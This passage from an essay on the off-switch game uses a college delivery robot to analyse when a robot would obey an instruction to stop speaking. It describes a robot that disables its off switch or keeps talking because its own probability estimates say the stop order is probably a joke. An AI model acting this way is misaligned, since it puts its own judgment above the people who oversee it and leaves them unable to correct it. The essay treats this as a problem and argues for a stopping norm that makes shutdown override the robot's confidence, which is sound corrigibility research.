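Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. In their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

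The door example shows how this could happen on a small scale. Suppose the robot hears conversation, which lowers its belief in an exam to 0.0005, and it begins to speak. Someone says, "Stop, this is an exam." Suppose people say this in 99% of the exams that a robot interrupts. If the robot thinks people also say it in one break in 1,000, perhaps as a joke, its belief in an exam rises to 0.33 and it stops. If it thinks they say it in one break in 100, its belief rises only to 0.047, which is below the switching threshold of 0.074, so it keeps talking.

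If the robot's figures are accurate, 95% of such objections come during breaks, and people are better off on average when it continues. But people most need to be able to stop a robot when its figures are wrong, either because it is overconfident or because the true context is missing from its list.

Another reply, which applies to contexts but not to objectives, is that contexts keep changing. A robot that learns a fixed objective may eventually have no doubt left about it. But a robot that was certain of its context an hour ago can still learn from the person in charge, because an exam may have started or ended since then. The reply is weaker when the robot has a perfect timetable for every room, since it then has nothing left to ask about the context.

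The strongest answer, at least for a delivery robot, is to make stopping a norm of its own. The college could require the robot to stop whenever the person in charge of a room tells it to, in every context, with a violation cost of 20. The robot can gain at most 4 by finishing its message, so it should stop even if it is certain that the room is on a break. Its reason to stop no longer depends on doubt about the context or anyone's objective. The college would lose up to 4 whenever the person in charge was mistaken, but that is a small loss to accept for protection against a robot that is confident and wrong.

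The remaining uncertainty is then about who is speaking. A robot that is certain of a break will obey only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance (4/20) that the speaker is in charge. A designer who wanted the robot to stop for anyone could extend the norm to everyone in the room, but then any student could silence it for fun.
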